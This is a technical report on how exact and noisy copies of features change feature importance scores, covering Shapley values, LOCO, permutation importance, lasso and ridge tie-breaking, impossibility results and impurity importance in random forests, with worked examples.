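# How duplicated and correlated features change feature importance scores

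## What importance scores measure and what a copied feature does to them

Feature importance scores measure how much each input variable matters for predicting an outcome. A geneticist may use them to rank thousands of genes by their relevance to a disease and decide which to study in the laboratory first. A bank's engineers may use them to see which inputs drive their credit model. The scores become hard to interpret when two inputs carry the same information, like height in centimetres and height in inches, or nearly the same information, like two blood-pressure readings taken a minute apart. Some scores split the credit between the two inputs, some give each input all of it, and some give both inputs none. For a few, the result depends on which input the software happened to use.

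The *target*, written Y, is the outcome to predict, and the *features*, written X1, X2 and so on, are the inputs. A *fitted model* is a rule, learned from a sample of past cases, for turning features into predictions. Its *prediction error* is the average penalty on new cases, where the penalty is usually the squared difference between prediction and target. *Correlation*, written ρ, measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. It is 1 or −1 when the relation is exactly linear and 0 when there is no linear relation.

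### The value of a set of features

Many importance scores rest on one question, asked over and over: how well can anyone predict Y from this set of features and no others? The *value function* v(S) puts a number on it for a set S. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, define it as a fall in error:

v(S) = (error of the best constant prediction) − (error of the best prediction from the features in S)

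A constant prediction uses no features, so v of the empty set is 0. Adding features to S can never lower v, because the best rule does not have to use them. In *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) require only these two properties of a value function. They also allow other measures of predictive power, such as mutual information (how many bits of information the features provide about the target).

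With squared error, the best prediction from S is the average of Y among cases with the same values of those features, E[Y | S]. The value is then the variance of that average:

v(S) = Var(E[Y | S])

This is the *explained variance*, the part of Y's variation that the features in S account for. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) builds its measures on the same quantity. Software usually reports a related measure, R². The documentation for *RandomForestRegressor* in the Python library scikit-learn defines R² as one minus the ratio of the model's squared errors to the total squared variation of Y.

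The definition of v refers to the population the data come from, not to a fitted model, which may use the features badly or use only some of them.

### One example, with a copy added

Let X1 and X2 be independent standard normal variables (bell-shaped, mean 0, variance 1), and let

Y = X1 + X2 + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has no connection with either feature. Someone who knows only X1 does best to predict X1, since X2 averages zero. That prediction has variance 1, so v({X1}) = 1, and by the same reasoning v({X2}) = 1. Someone who knows both predicts X1 + X2, which has variance 2, so v({X1, X2}) = 2. The size of the noise does not enter. It only limits R²: if the noise has variance 0.5, Y has variance 2.5, and the best possible R² is 0.8.

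Now add a third column, C, identical to X1. On its own C is worth 1, as X1 is. The pair X1 and C is also worth 1, because the second column repeats the first. C and X2 together are worth 2, and so are all three. Once a set contains either X1 or C, adding the other changes nothing. Catav and colleagues make this the formal definition of duplication: for every set S of the remaining features,

v(S ∪ {X1, C}) = v(S ∪ {X1}) = v(S ∪ {C}).

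A *copy*, or clone, is a feature identical to another in the data or a one-to-one recoding of it, such as a length in inches instead of centimetres, or the logarithm of a price instead of the price. Recodings satisfy the equation because the best rule can always undo the recoding. A linear regression can't take logarithms, though, so it treats the price and its logarithm as two different features. Some pairs that are not copies also satisfy the equation. Two features with the same sign but unrelated sizes are interchangeable for predicting anything that depends only on the sign, but you can't reconstruct one from the other.

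Real tables contain noisy copies more often than exact ones. A *noisy copy* is a feature with a strong but imperfect correlation ρ with another. Altmann's example in *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features* is a model of heart-attack risk that uses a person's weight yesterday, to which somebody adds the person's weight today. In the running example, let N be a mix of X1 and independent noise, with variance 1 and correlation ρ with X1. Cho and Joseph show that when the target is X1, X1 alone has value 1, N alone has value ρ², and the two together have value 1. Adding X2 to the target changes none of these values. At ρ = 0.9, N alone has value 0.81. Adding N to X1 gains nothing, while adding X1 to N gains 0.19, so the two are not interchangeable as exact copies are. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) uses almost this set-up as a test case, with a target x1 + x2 and a third feature equal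 to x1 plus a very small disturbance.

Two highly correlated features can both be needed to predict a target. Suppose the features are a person's weight today and yesterday, and the target is the change between them. If the two weights have equal variances and a correlation of 0.99, either one alone explains 0.5% of the target's variance, while both together explain all of it.

A feature can also be redundant only given several others. For example, a dataset might include a questionnaire's total score, T = X1 + X2, along with its two items. If the items are independent and have equal variance, T has a correlation of only 0.71 with each, but it adds no information once both are present. Any two of X1, X2 and T determine the third. With ten such items, the correlation between the total and each item drops to 0.32, and a search for highly correlated pairs will miss the redundancy.

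| Set of features | Third feature is C (exact copy of X1) | Third feature is N (noisy copy, ρ = 0.9) | Third feature is T (X1 + X2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| third feature alone | 1 | 0.81 | 2 |
| X1 and third feature | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| X2 and third feature | 2 | 1.81 | 2 |
| all three | 2 | 2 | 2 |

### Why the data cannot settle which copy a model uses

Give a linear regression the columns X1, C and X2. Its best prediction is

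aX1 + bC + X2, for any a and b with a + b = 1.

The coefficient pairs (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) and (3, −2) produce the same prediction for every case, because X1 and C are always equal. Their errors are therefore the same on old and new data, and a larger sample does not help choose between them. Cho and Joseph make the general point that when inputs are perfectly correlated, the joint distribution of the data does not identify which of them have non-zero coefficients. The models differ only on cases where X1 and C disagree, which do not exist in the data, although some importance scores create them. A non-linear model can combine X1 and C in still more ways, such as using X1 when the value is positive and C when it is negative.

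What fixes a and b is the learning procedure.

- Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to a² + b² to the error, and for a given sum a + b that penalty is smallest when a = b, so the copies get equal coefficients. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove this for every strictly convex penalty.
- The lasso penalises |a| + |b| instead, which comes to the same amount for every split with no negative part, so there is no unique solution and the software returns one of the tied answers.
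- A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which cuts the data in two again and again at a threshold on some feature. Cuts on X1 and on C are equally good, scikit-learn's implementation breaks such ties at random, and each copy ends up with about half of the cuts.

Both penalties also pull a + b slightly below 1. The fitting algorithm determines how the lasso's tie is broken. In *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010) fit the lasso by updating one coefficient at a time, starting from zero. Under their update rule, the copy that comes first in the table takes the whole coefficient and the second stays at zero, so swapping the two columns would reverse the result.

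Ties of this kind are specific to exact copies. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) proves that the lasso solution is unique with probability one when the feature values have a continuous distribution, which covers noisy copies. However, the lasso still tends to keep one of two highly correlated features and drop the other, and a new sample may reverse the choice. When a tree compares a feature with an even slightly noisy copy at every cut, it always uses the cleaner of the two for the first cut. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) calls this effect masking.

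*Reporting a regular medical doctor index* describes the same difference between procedures in applied work. It uses health records in which one column counts visits to family physicians and another counts all outpatient visits. In its methods section, it warns that a forest will generally spread importance evenly over two such columns while the lasso will keep one and remove the other, so a reader comparing the two rankings could mistake a difference between algorithms for a difference between predictors.

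### The kinds of score

One family of scores is based on v(S), the value of a set of features S. *Marginal importance* is the value of a feature used alone, v({j}). *Conditional importance* is the value lost when the feature is removed from the full set. *LOCO* (leave-one-covariate-out) estimates this loss by refitting the model without the feature and recording the rise in error. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, is the value a feature adds to the features before it, averaged over all possible orderings. *Dependency-based measures* use a general measure of statistical dependence between features and target instead of a model's error. Other scores are designed to stay the same when a feature is copied. Catav and colleagues propose one such score, the largest increase in v from adding the feature to any set.

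Other scores are computed from one fitted model, so they depend on its a and b, or on their equivalents in a non-linear model. *Impurity importance*, or MDI, is the total reduction in impurity from all the tree splits on a feature. For a numerical target, impurity is the variance within each branch. *Permutation importance* is the rise in the model's error after shuffling one feature's values among the cases, and *conditional permutation* shuffles them only among cases with similar values for the other features. *SHAP* uses Shapley values to divide a single prediction among the model's inputs.

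### What "dilutes" and "inflates" leave open

People often say that correlated features dilute or inflate importance scores, but either word can refer to two different quantities. The *score per copy* is the importance of one member of a set of copies. The *group total* is the sum over all the copies, which is compared with the feature's score before it was copied. Suppose X1 scores 1 by itself, and we then add a copy, C. If each scores ½, the score per copy has halved and the group total is unchanged. If each scores 1, the score per copy is unchanged and the group total has doubled. If each scores 0, both quantities have fallen to 0. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* uses "dilute the dominance of any single correlated feature" to mean that a forest that considers random subsets of features spreads credit more evenly within the group. A reader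 could easily take "dilute" to mean that the group total falls.

In this report, *dilution* means a fall in importance caused by adding a copy, always with a note of whether the score per copy or the group total falls. *Inflation*, or double-counting, means a rise in the group total caused by adding a copy that brings no new information.

Copying a feature can lower the score of each copy while raising their combined score. In a test from *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* (2023), the target is a number written with three independent random bits, so by symmetry each bit has an importance of one third. When a clone of the first bit is added, that bit and its clone score 0.202 each, or 0.404 together, and the other two bits fall to 0.298 each.

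In an example from Catav and colleagues, copying one feature raises the scores of the unrelated features. The target is true when f1 is true and at least one of f2 and f3 is true. Shapley values computed with mutual information give f1 a score of 0.65 and the other two 0.15 each. When three more copies of f1 are added to the table, each copy scores 0.15, and f2 and f3 rise to 0.18 each. In a ranking by column, f1 falls from first place to last, although its four copies together still score about 0.59, more than three times as much as either f2 or f3.

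Both examples divide credit by averaging over the orders in which features are added, and in both, copying a feature makes it likelier that the feature or one of its copies is added early. The effect on the other features depends on how the features work together. In the first example, a bit adds less to the value when another bit is already present, so the uncopied bits lose credit by being added later. In the second, f2 adds more once f1 is present, so it gains credit.

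Two scores can also disagree about the same data. Altmann simulated a target equal to the sum of four features plus a little noise, and raised the correlation between the first two from 0 to 0.99. In a random forest, permutation importance moved the correlated pair to the top of the ranking, while LOCO fell almost to zero for the pair and rose for the two independent features. Altmann attributes the rise under permutation to shuffling, which created cases unlike those the forest was trained on. But both correlated features act on the target, so this design does more than add a copy. At a correlation of 0.99, X1 alone predicts the target far better than an independent feature does, with v({X1}) nearly 4 against 1, yet removing X1 while its partner stays in the model loses only 0.02.

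## Choosing the question the score should answer

Permutation importance and LOCO ranked Altmann's features in opposite ways because permutation importance measures how much a fitted forest relies on a column, while LOCO measures the predictive value lost without it. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) starts with a similar disagreement. A data scientist fits a random forest to 731 days of bike rentals, computes both scores, and finds that they rank features such as temperature, season and humidity differently. She has to decide what she wants to know before she can say which feature matters most.

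### The model or the data

The first decision is whether the score should describe a fitted model or the data behind it. Catav and colleagues call questions about the data "natural". They combine this choice with whether the score covers all cases ("global") or a single case ("local"), which gives four scenarios.

| | Describe the model | Describe the data ("natural") |
|---|---|---|
| All cases (global) | An engineer looks for bugs, or for inputs the model is too sensitive to | A scientist ranks genes by their relation to a disease |
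| One case (local) | A customer asks why a lender's model refused a loan | A doctor looks for the cancerous places in a patient's CT scan |

Suppose the expression levels of several genes rise and fall together. The scientist considers these genes equally important because they carry the same information about the disease. A model trained on the same data may use only a few of them, and the engineer wants to know which ones. Now suppose a lasso puts its whole coefficient on X1 and none on C. The engineer can correctly say that C has no importance because the model doesn't use it, but that answer would mislead the scientist.

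In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) tested two versions of SHAP on both kinds of question. One version credits only the features the model uses, while the other also spreads credit to features correlated with them. For the question about the model, they trained a logistic regression on public loan records to predict default, then set each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values, one after another, up to ten. Predicted risk fell much faster with the first version's ranking. This result was almost guaranteed because changing a feature the model ignores can't change its prediction, but a refused applicant needs to know which features do change it.

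The experiment on the data question used gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. With a lasso, the version of the score that spreads credit recovered more of the 40 genes at every position in the ranking. Using an elastic net instead, which shares coefficients among correlated features, also spread the credit, even under the version that credits only features the model uses. So changing the model can have some of the same effect as changing the score.

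In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose that the analyst first define a population quantity and treat any fitted model as a tool for estimating it. Refitting a model and perturbing its inputs can then be two ways to estimate the same quantity. However, they assume that no input is an exact function of the others, and they suggest removing repeated features beforehand or picking one to represent the group. Without that step, a score can depend on which of several equally well-fitting models the algorithm returned.

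Yasenov and Adams-Cohen split the total error of an importance estimate into two parts. The first is the gap between a feature's importance in the population and the importance that the fitted model implies. The second is the gap between that implied importance and its estimate from a finite test sample. A larger test sample shrinks only the second gap.

### Four questions about the data

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen define four targets for describing the data. Three are the marginal, conditional and Shapley importance already described. Conditional importance is v(F) − v(F without j), where F is the full set of features. The fourth target, *structural importance*, is 1 if no function of the features other than j reproduces the best prediction from F, and 0 otherwise.

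With squared error, structural importance is a yes-or-no version of conditional importance, because a feature's conditional importance is zero exactly when the other features can reproduce the best prediction.

In the running example, Y = X1 + X2 + noise, all four targets give X1 and X2 a score of 1 each. They part ways once the table has a third column:

| Target | With exact copy C: X1, C, X2 | With noisy copy N (ρ = 0.9): X1, N, X2 |
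|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Marginal | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.81, 1 |
| Conditional | 0, 0, 1 | 0.19, 0, 1 |
| Shapley | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.595, 0.405, 1 |

The zeros for X1 and C are correct, since removing either column alone loses nothing. But an analyst who deletes every feature that scores zero would delete both, and the value of the table would drop from 2 to 1.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use a different example to show how far apart the targets can be. Let Z, W and U be independent standard normal variables. The target is a product, Y = ZW + noise, and the table also holds a proxy for Z,

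Q = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) U,

with ρ strictly between −1 and 1. The analyst sees Z, W and Q.

All three marginal importances are 0 because no feature predicts ZW alone. Given only Z, the expected value of ZW is still zero, because W is as likely to be negative as positive, and the same holds given only W or only Q. Z and W together predict ZW exactly, which explains its full variance of 1. The best prediction from W and Q is ρQW, which explains ρ² of the variance. Z and Q without W explain none. Removing Z from the full set therefore lowers the explained variance by 1 − ρ², removing W lowers it by 1, and removing Q lowers it by 0.

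Shapley importance averages the value each feature adds across the six orderings of W, Q and Z. Q adds value only in the ordering W, Q, Z, where it adds ρ², so its score is ρ²/6. The same calculation gives Z a score of 1/2 − ρ²/3 and W a score of 1/2 + ρ²/6, and the three scores add up to 1.

| Target, at ρ = 0.9 | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
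| Shapley | 0.23 | 0.635 | 0.135 |

Q does not appear in the formula for Y but still gets Shapley credit. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen do not count this as an error, because Q helps predict Y when W is known and Z is not.

Each target suits a different decision. Marginal importance suits screening a long list of variables, judging a cheap measurement by itself, or finding a substitute for an unavailable one. But it would have discarded Z and W, so screening with it is risky when features work in combination. Conditional importance suits decisions about buying data. For example, a hospital that already records X1 and X2 gains nothing by paying for C. Shapley importance suits dividing credit among several measurements of the same thing. Structural importance shows whether a variable belongs in the prediction at all, but not how much it matters.

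Ewald and colleagues add a question that falls between these. A doctor may ask whether a biomarker is related to a disease, whether the best prediction requires it, or whether a chosen group G of other biomarkers could replace it. With a value function, the answer to the last question is v(G ∪ {j}) − v(G). The effect of a copy on this answer depends on G. With G = {X2}, X1 still scores 1 even if its copy C is in the table, but with G = {X2, C} it scores 0. Ewald and colleagues stress that no single score can answer more than one of the doctor's questions.

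None of these targets measures causes. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, treat causal importance as a separate question, such as how the outcome would have changed if Mary had been five years younger. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, describe a feature that helps predict an outcome without causing it. In their example, smoking causes cancer and also makes people chew gum, and doctors recommend gum for earaches. If smoking isn't recorded, earache alone doesn't help predict cancer, but it does help when the data also include gum chewing, because a gum chewer without an earache is more likely to smoke.

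### How much credit should a copy get?

Two analysts who both want the score to describe the data can still disagree about how to score copied features. *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* defends a lower score for a copied feature on the ground that information "becomes less valuable, as it becomes common knowledge". Adding a copy to the data does not improve prediction, so the total importance stays the same and must be divided among the copies.

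Catav and colleagues think this is the wrong result for a scientist. If she suspects that a biological mechanism causes a disease, she may measure many proteins that the mechanism triggers. When those proteins share credit, each one ranks lower because she measured so many of them. Catav and colleagues want a feature's score to stay the same when a copy is added, and they accept that the scores may then sum to more than the value of the whole table. Chen and colleagues also considered a scientist with correlated genes, but they were content to spread the credit. Spreading credit is less of a problem when the reader adds up the scores in a group before comparing it with other features. Catav and colleagues have the better argument when the reader ranks features individually and tests the top twenty in the laboratory.

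The objection changes when scores determine payments. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) considers two sellers, A and B, with identical features. Under Shapley values, each receives half the payment. If A lists her feature a second time, she receives two thirds and B one third, although A has added no information. The paper therefore requires that a feature and its copies together earn no more than the feature earned before, plus a small tolerance. A method that gives every copy the feature's original score would break this rule badly, since one extra listing would double A's income.

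*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that Shapley values fail a requirement of this kind when features have diminishing returns and copies add nothing. Leaving out one feature at a time meets the requirement because both copies score zero, but *A Marketplace for Data* rejects that result because the features may be very valuable together. The Banzhaf value also meets the requirement and is more useful. It averages a feature's added value over all sets of the other features, with equal weight. When a feature is copied once, half of those sets contain the copy, and the feature adds nothing to them. The feature and its copy each receive half the old score, so their total stays the same.

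For people who want to explain a model, a copy that the model doesn't use should get zero, however well it predicts. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists this rule among its axioms as Dummy, which gives zero to any feature the model ignores. The rule has a weakness in audits, because a zero can hide a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive feature that its builders excluded. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to US health survey data and left out body mass index. The version of SHAP that spreads credit among correlated features still gave body mass index some importance. They suggest using this version to check for indirect dependence, though a plain correlation analysis can also find inputs that stand in for an excluded feature.

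Reyero Lobo and colleagues would credit a feature only for information that the other features don't provide. Their "minimal axiom" sets a feature's importance to zero exactly when the feature adds no information about Y once all the others are known. In their house-price example, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap, so someone measuring unique contributions should discount both, while the neighbourhood adds information of its own. They grant that the discount makes less sense for someone who only cares about useful predictors.

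Verdinelli and Wasserman call the same discount for correlated features "correlation distortion". They accept that a LOCO of zero is technically right for a perfectly correlated feature, but they expect readers to conclude that Y does not depend on it. They propose a measure of importance that ignores how features vary together, which in a linear model would be the squared coefficient.

With exact copies, that proposal doesn't give a unique score, because different coefficients fit equally well. The importance of X1 could be 1, 0, ¼ or 9, depending on which of the equally good models one uses. Verdinelli and Wasserman's modified LOCO divides the score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. This handles the noisy copy well, giving X1 a score of 0.19/0.19 = 1, but with an exact copy the score becomes 0/0. They call removing the effect of correlation a "Faustian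 bargain" because the corrected scores bring new biases, especially where the data have few cases.

*MCIR* (2026) keeps the replaceability rule but compares each feature only with a chosen neighbourhood of other features. Its score measures what the feature adds to that neighbourhood, and is zero if the neighbourhood already determines the feature. If C is among the neighbours of X1 but X1 is not among the neighbours of C, C can keep its credit while X1 gets none. The analyst's choice of neighbourhoods therefore determines which feature gets credit, and *MCIR* acknowledges that the score cannot tell an original from its copy without outside information.

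### Three demands that no score can meet together

Part of this disagreement is unavoidable. Consider three reasonable demands on a score:

- *Full division*: the scores sum to v(F).
- *Equal treatment*: identical features get identical scores.
- *Copy invariance*: adding a copy of a feature leaves that feature's score unchanged.

No score can satisfy all three. Let Y = X, where X has variance 1.

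1. With X alone in the table, v(F) = 1, so by full division X scores 1.
2. Add a copy C. By copy invariance X still scores 1, and by equal treatment C scores 1 as well.
3. The scores now sum to 2, but v({X, C}) is still 1, which contradicts full division.

Any two of the demands can be met together. Shapley values divide the full value and treat copies equally, but X's score falls from 1 to ½ when its copy C is added. Marginal importance treats copies equally and doesn't change when a copy is added, but the scores then sum to twice the full value. A third method goes through the columns from left to right and credits each with what it adds to the columns before it. This divides the full value, and existing scores don't change when a copy is added, provided new copies always go at the end. X then keeps its 1 and C gets 0, only because C comes later in the table.

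The contradiction arises only when the copy is exact. If N is a noisy copy of X, a score could give all the importance to X and none to N without treating identical features differently. But few analysts would want such a score, because it would jump when the copy became exact. At ρ = 0.999, N would score 0 even though it explains 99.8% of the variance of Y by itself, and at ρ = 1, equal treatment would force its score up to that of X.

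Harel and colleagues reach a contradiction without requiring full division or equal treatment. They require that when a model predicts the target perfectly, each feature have the same importance in the model as in the data. Suppose two identical features, such as height in centimetres and height in inches, fully determine the target. One perfect model uses only centimetres, so inches have zero importance in that model and therefore in the data. Another uses only inches, so centimetres have zero importance in the data too. Both features then have zero importance even though they determine the target, but a set of features with any value should contain at least one with non-zero importance. So giving up full division doesn't produce a score that serves both the engineer and the scientist.

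Their other theorem, on the choice between local and global scores, applies to the copy-invariant score of Catav and colleagues, which is the largest increase in value from adding a feature to any set of features. Suppose that in one case feature f0 is worth 0 alone, f1 is worth 1, and both together are worth 2, while in another case f0, f1 and the pair are each worth 1. The score of f0 is 1 in both cases. But if we average the values first, f0 is worth 0.5 alone, f1 is worth 1, and both together are worth 1.5, so the score of f0 is only 0.5. Shapley values don't have this problem because they are averages. A scientist who uses this score for its copy invariance can't also read the global score as the average of individual patients' scores.

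Many readers look at the ranking of features more than the scores. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when retraining can reverse the order of two features' scores, no ranking can be faithful (it places one feature above another whenever the model's scores do), stable (the same for every model that training might produce) and complete (it orders every pair). Suppose one training run scores X1 above C and another scores C above X1. A complete ranking has to put one of them on top, say X1. A stable ranking then keeps X1 on top for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that scores C higher. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had importance rankings that were unstable under retraining.

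The proof assumes only that training can produce both orders, not that it produces them equally often, so it can cover features that are correlated without being identical. Caraker and colleagues derive an even split between the orders from symmetry, which holds for exact copies and for two equally noisy readings of the same quantity. The symmetry doesn't hold for X1 and N because X1 is the better predictor, and with enough data a good learning procedure will usually favour it.

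Their remedy is to give up completeness. Averaging the scores over many training runs gives interchangeable features the same expected score, so they tie in the ranking. The theorem also does not apply to a procedure that always returns the same model. For example, the lasso that always favours the first copy in the table gives a faithful, stable and complete ranking as long as the column order stays the same.

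## Impurity-based importance in trees, forests and boosting

Impurity importance, or MDI, comes with every fitted tree, so it is often the first score an analyst sees. Each feature's score is its share of the variation in Y that the trees explain. When a feature has a copy, the shares that the feature and its copy receive depend on how the trees choose their splits.

### From splits to scores

A regression tree starts with all cases in one group, or *node*, and looks for the feature and threshold that best divide the node in two, such as "X1 below 0.3". The impurity of a node is the variance of Y among its cases. If a split sends a share s of the cases to the left and the rest to the right, it lowers the impurity by

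Var(Y in the node) − s · Var(Y on the left) − (1 − s) · Var(Y on the right).

The training algorithm makes the split with the largest reduction in impurity, then repeats this in each of the two new nodes until it meets a stopping rule. A feature's MDI is the sum of the reductions from every split on that feature, each multiplied by the fraction of cases that reach the node. A forest's MDI is the average over its trees. When the target is a category, trees are usually built using the Gini index or entropy (the uncertainty about the category, in bits) as the measure of impurity.

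Suppose X1 and X2 are each 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and Y = 2X1 + X2. Y takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so its variance is 1.25. Splitting on X1 leaves the groups {0, 1} and {2, 3}, each with variance 0.25, so X1 scores 1. Splitting both groups on X2 removes the remaining 0.25, which is X2's score. If the table also contains a copy of X1, the first split may use the copy instead, and then the copy scores 1 and X1 scores 0.

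In any tree, the MDI scores sum to the variance of Y minus the average variance in the final nodes, because each split starts from the impurity left by the one before it. Scornet (2020) points out in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* that this sum, divided by the variance of Y, is the tree's R² on its training data. A copy of a feature doesn't let a tree divide the cases in any new way, so it can't raise the R² a tree can reach, and any importance it gets has to come from other features.

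In the running example, Y = X1 + X2 + noise, X1 and X2 are independent, so a split on X1 leaves the variance of the X2 part unchanged. Deep trees therefore give X1 and X2 a score of 1 each. After we add C, a copy of X1, any split on X1 could equally be made on C. X1 and C together still score 1, but MDI alone doesn't determine how that score is divided between them.

The total can include noise. When a tree keeps splitting until each final node holds one case, it fits its training data perfectly, and Scornet shows that its scores then sum to the whole variance of Y. With noise of variance 0.5, that sum is 2.5 in the running example, although the features can explain only 2. Gilles Louppe's thesis, *Understanding Random Forests*, demonstrates the problem with 120 cases and a target that was a coin flip unrelated to any of the five features. The scores summed to about 1 bit, and a feature with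 a different value in every case scored nearly three times as much as a feature with two values. The same bias is likely to favour an exact measurement somewhat over its rounded copy. Scornet advises against computing MDI from fully grown trees.

The original 1984 definition of importance for single trees didn't have a fixed total. As Louppe recounts, it credited a feature at every node for its best *surrogate split*, the split on that feature that most closely imitates the tree's own split. An exact copy imitates the original perfectly, so both features would get full credit. Importance measures for forests omit surrogates because random choices already give each feature some chance to appear in the trees.

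### Louppe's theorem for random splits

At each node, a random forest draws K of the p features at random and compares only the splits on those. With K = p the tree always considers every feature. With K = 1 the feature is a random pick, and Louppe calls the result *totally randomized trees*. For these trees *Understanding Random Forests* proves an exact formula, under idealised conditions. The features and target are categorical, each split opens one branch per value, every branch uses all p features, and both the number of cases and the number of trees are infinite. Then

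MDI(Xj) = Σₖ 1/C(p, k) · 1/(p − k) · Σ_B I(Xj; Y | B),

where k runs from 0 to p − 1, the inner sum covers every set B of k other features, and C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from p.

The term I(Xj; Y | B) is a *conditional mutual information*, the number of bits that Xj adds about Y for someone who already knows the features in B. When a branch reaches a split on Xj, the splits above it have fixed the values of some other features, and B is the set of those features. The two fractions in front give the probability that a branch uses exactly the features in B, in any order, and then Xj. Added up over all sets of a given size k, these probabilities come to 1/p, so every size counts equally. With two features the formula reduces to

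MDI(X1) = ½ I(X1; Y) + ½ I(X1; Y | X2).

With two features, X1's score is the average of the information it gives about Y on its own and the information it adds once X2 is known. The scores of all p features sum to the information they give about Y together. A feature scores 0 only if it adds no information about Y to any set of the other features, and including such a feature in the table does not change the other scores.

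The formula also holds for a numerical target if we use variance as the impurity and replace the mutual information with v(B ∪ {j}) − v(B). Both versions average the value that Xj adds over all the orders in which a branch can use the features. This average is the Shapley value. *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (Sutera, Louppe and colleagues, 2021) proves this for categorical targets, with v(S) = I(Y; S). The Shapley scores already given for the running example are therefore also its MDI scores from totally randomized trees, provided we first round the features into fine categories.

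### What an added copy does

Suppose the table has p features and we add a copy of Xj. Terms in which B contains the copy are zero, because Xj adds nothing once its copy is known. Louppe shows that every other term, for a set B of k features, keeps its value but has its weight multiplied by

(p − k)/(p + 1).

A branch uses the original features in some order, with k of them before Xj. The copy is equally likely to fall in any of p + 1 places in that order, and Xj keeps its credit only if the copy falls in one of the p − k places after it.

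In the running example, p = 2, so the factor is 2/3 for the term with no other feature known and 1/3 for the term with X2 known. Each term was ½, so X1's importance is now 1/3 + 1/6 = ½.

The factors average exactly ½ over all values of k. If a feature always adds the same amount, each copy therefore keeps half of the original score, and the group total stays the same. A feature that overlaps with others adds most when few of them are known, which is when the factor is largest, so each copy keeps more than half and the group total rises. A feature that only helps in combination with others adds most when many of them are known, so each copy keeps less than half and the group total falls.

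Duplicating Xj can raise or lower the scores of the other features, as with any Shapley value. In the formulas for those scores, sets without Xj lose weight by the same factor, while sets with Xj gain weight because a branch can now contain Xj, its copy or both.

Louppe tested the result on two problems. In the first, called XOR, X1 and X2 are coin flips and Y is true when exactly one of them is true. Neither feature reveals anything alone, and together they determine Y. As Louppe added copies of X1, the score of X1 fell and the score of X2 rose. The formula gives these values, in bits:

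| Copies of X1 added | Each copy of X1 (and X1 itself) | X1 and its copies together | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Even an analyst who added up the scores of all the copies would wrongly conclude that X2 matters six times as much as X1.

The second problem uses a digital display that shows the digits 0 to 9 equally often. Seven features record which of its lights are on. Together they determine the digit, so their scores sum to log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The lower-left light, which is on for 0, 2, 6 and 8, has the highest score, 0.656. After Louppe added five or more copies of it, its score was the lowest of the seven. The other lights' scores stayed about the same or fell slightly. Because the total is fixed, the combined score of the lower-left light and its copies must have been about the same as the light's original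 score, or slightly higher.

Louppe suggests breaking each score down by k, the number of other features already known, to tell a redundant feature from a useless one. The bottom light of the display is informative alone or alongside one or two other lights, but adds almost nothing when many are known. A useless feature would add nothing at any k. Louppe calls this whole chapter of the thesis exploratory, though its formulas have proofs.

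The effect of a copy also depends on tree depth. In totally randomized trees that stop after q levels, only the terms with k below q remain, which are the ones a copy affects least. With a single level, X1 and X2 in the running example score ½ each. After we add C, all three columns score 1/3, so the group total of X1 and C rises from ½ to 2/3, while X2 falls from ½ to 1/3.

### Masking

Most forests use K greater than 1, so each split uses the best of several candidate features. Louppe illustrates masking with a feature A that predicts Y perfectly and a feature B that is a slightly noisy copy of A. As a numerical example, let Y be a fair coin flip, let A equal Y, and let B equal Y in 99% of cases. Alone, A provides 1 bit of information about Y and B provides 0.92 bits. A adds 0.08 bits once B is known, but B adds nothing once A is known.

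With K = 1, A and B are equally likely to be at the top of the tree, so A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.46. With K = 2, the algorithm compares them at the top and always splits on A. Nothing remains for B to explain, so A scores 1 and B scores 0. The data are the same in both cases, and B is almost as good a predictor as A.

A score of 0 therefore no longer shows that a feature is irrelevant. Sutera and colleagues note that a feature with information no other feature carries still scores above 0 for any K, and that the scores still add up to a fixed total. But the scores are no longer Shapley values, and two features that add the same information to every set can score differently, because their values can differ in individual cases and a tree chooses its splits separately in each node. Exact copies avoid this problem because their values match in every case.

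Masking also depends on how many useless columns the table has. If we add a column of pure noise to A and B and keep K = 2, one in three draws at the top of the tree contains only B and the noise column, so the tree splits on B first. B's score rises from 0 to 0.31, and A's falls to 0.69.

The display problem shows the size of the effect when no feature is a near-perfect copy of another. Louppe grew 10,000 trees for each K:

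| Light | Score at K = 1 | Score at K = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.414 | 0.306 |
| Upper left | 0.583 | 0.799 |
| Upper right | 0.532 | 0.475 |
| Middle | 0.543 | 0.412 |
| Lower left | 0.658 | 0.835 |
| Lower right | 0.221 | 0.120 |
| Bottom | 0.368 | 0.372 |

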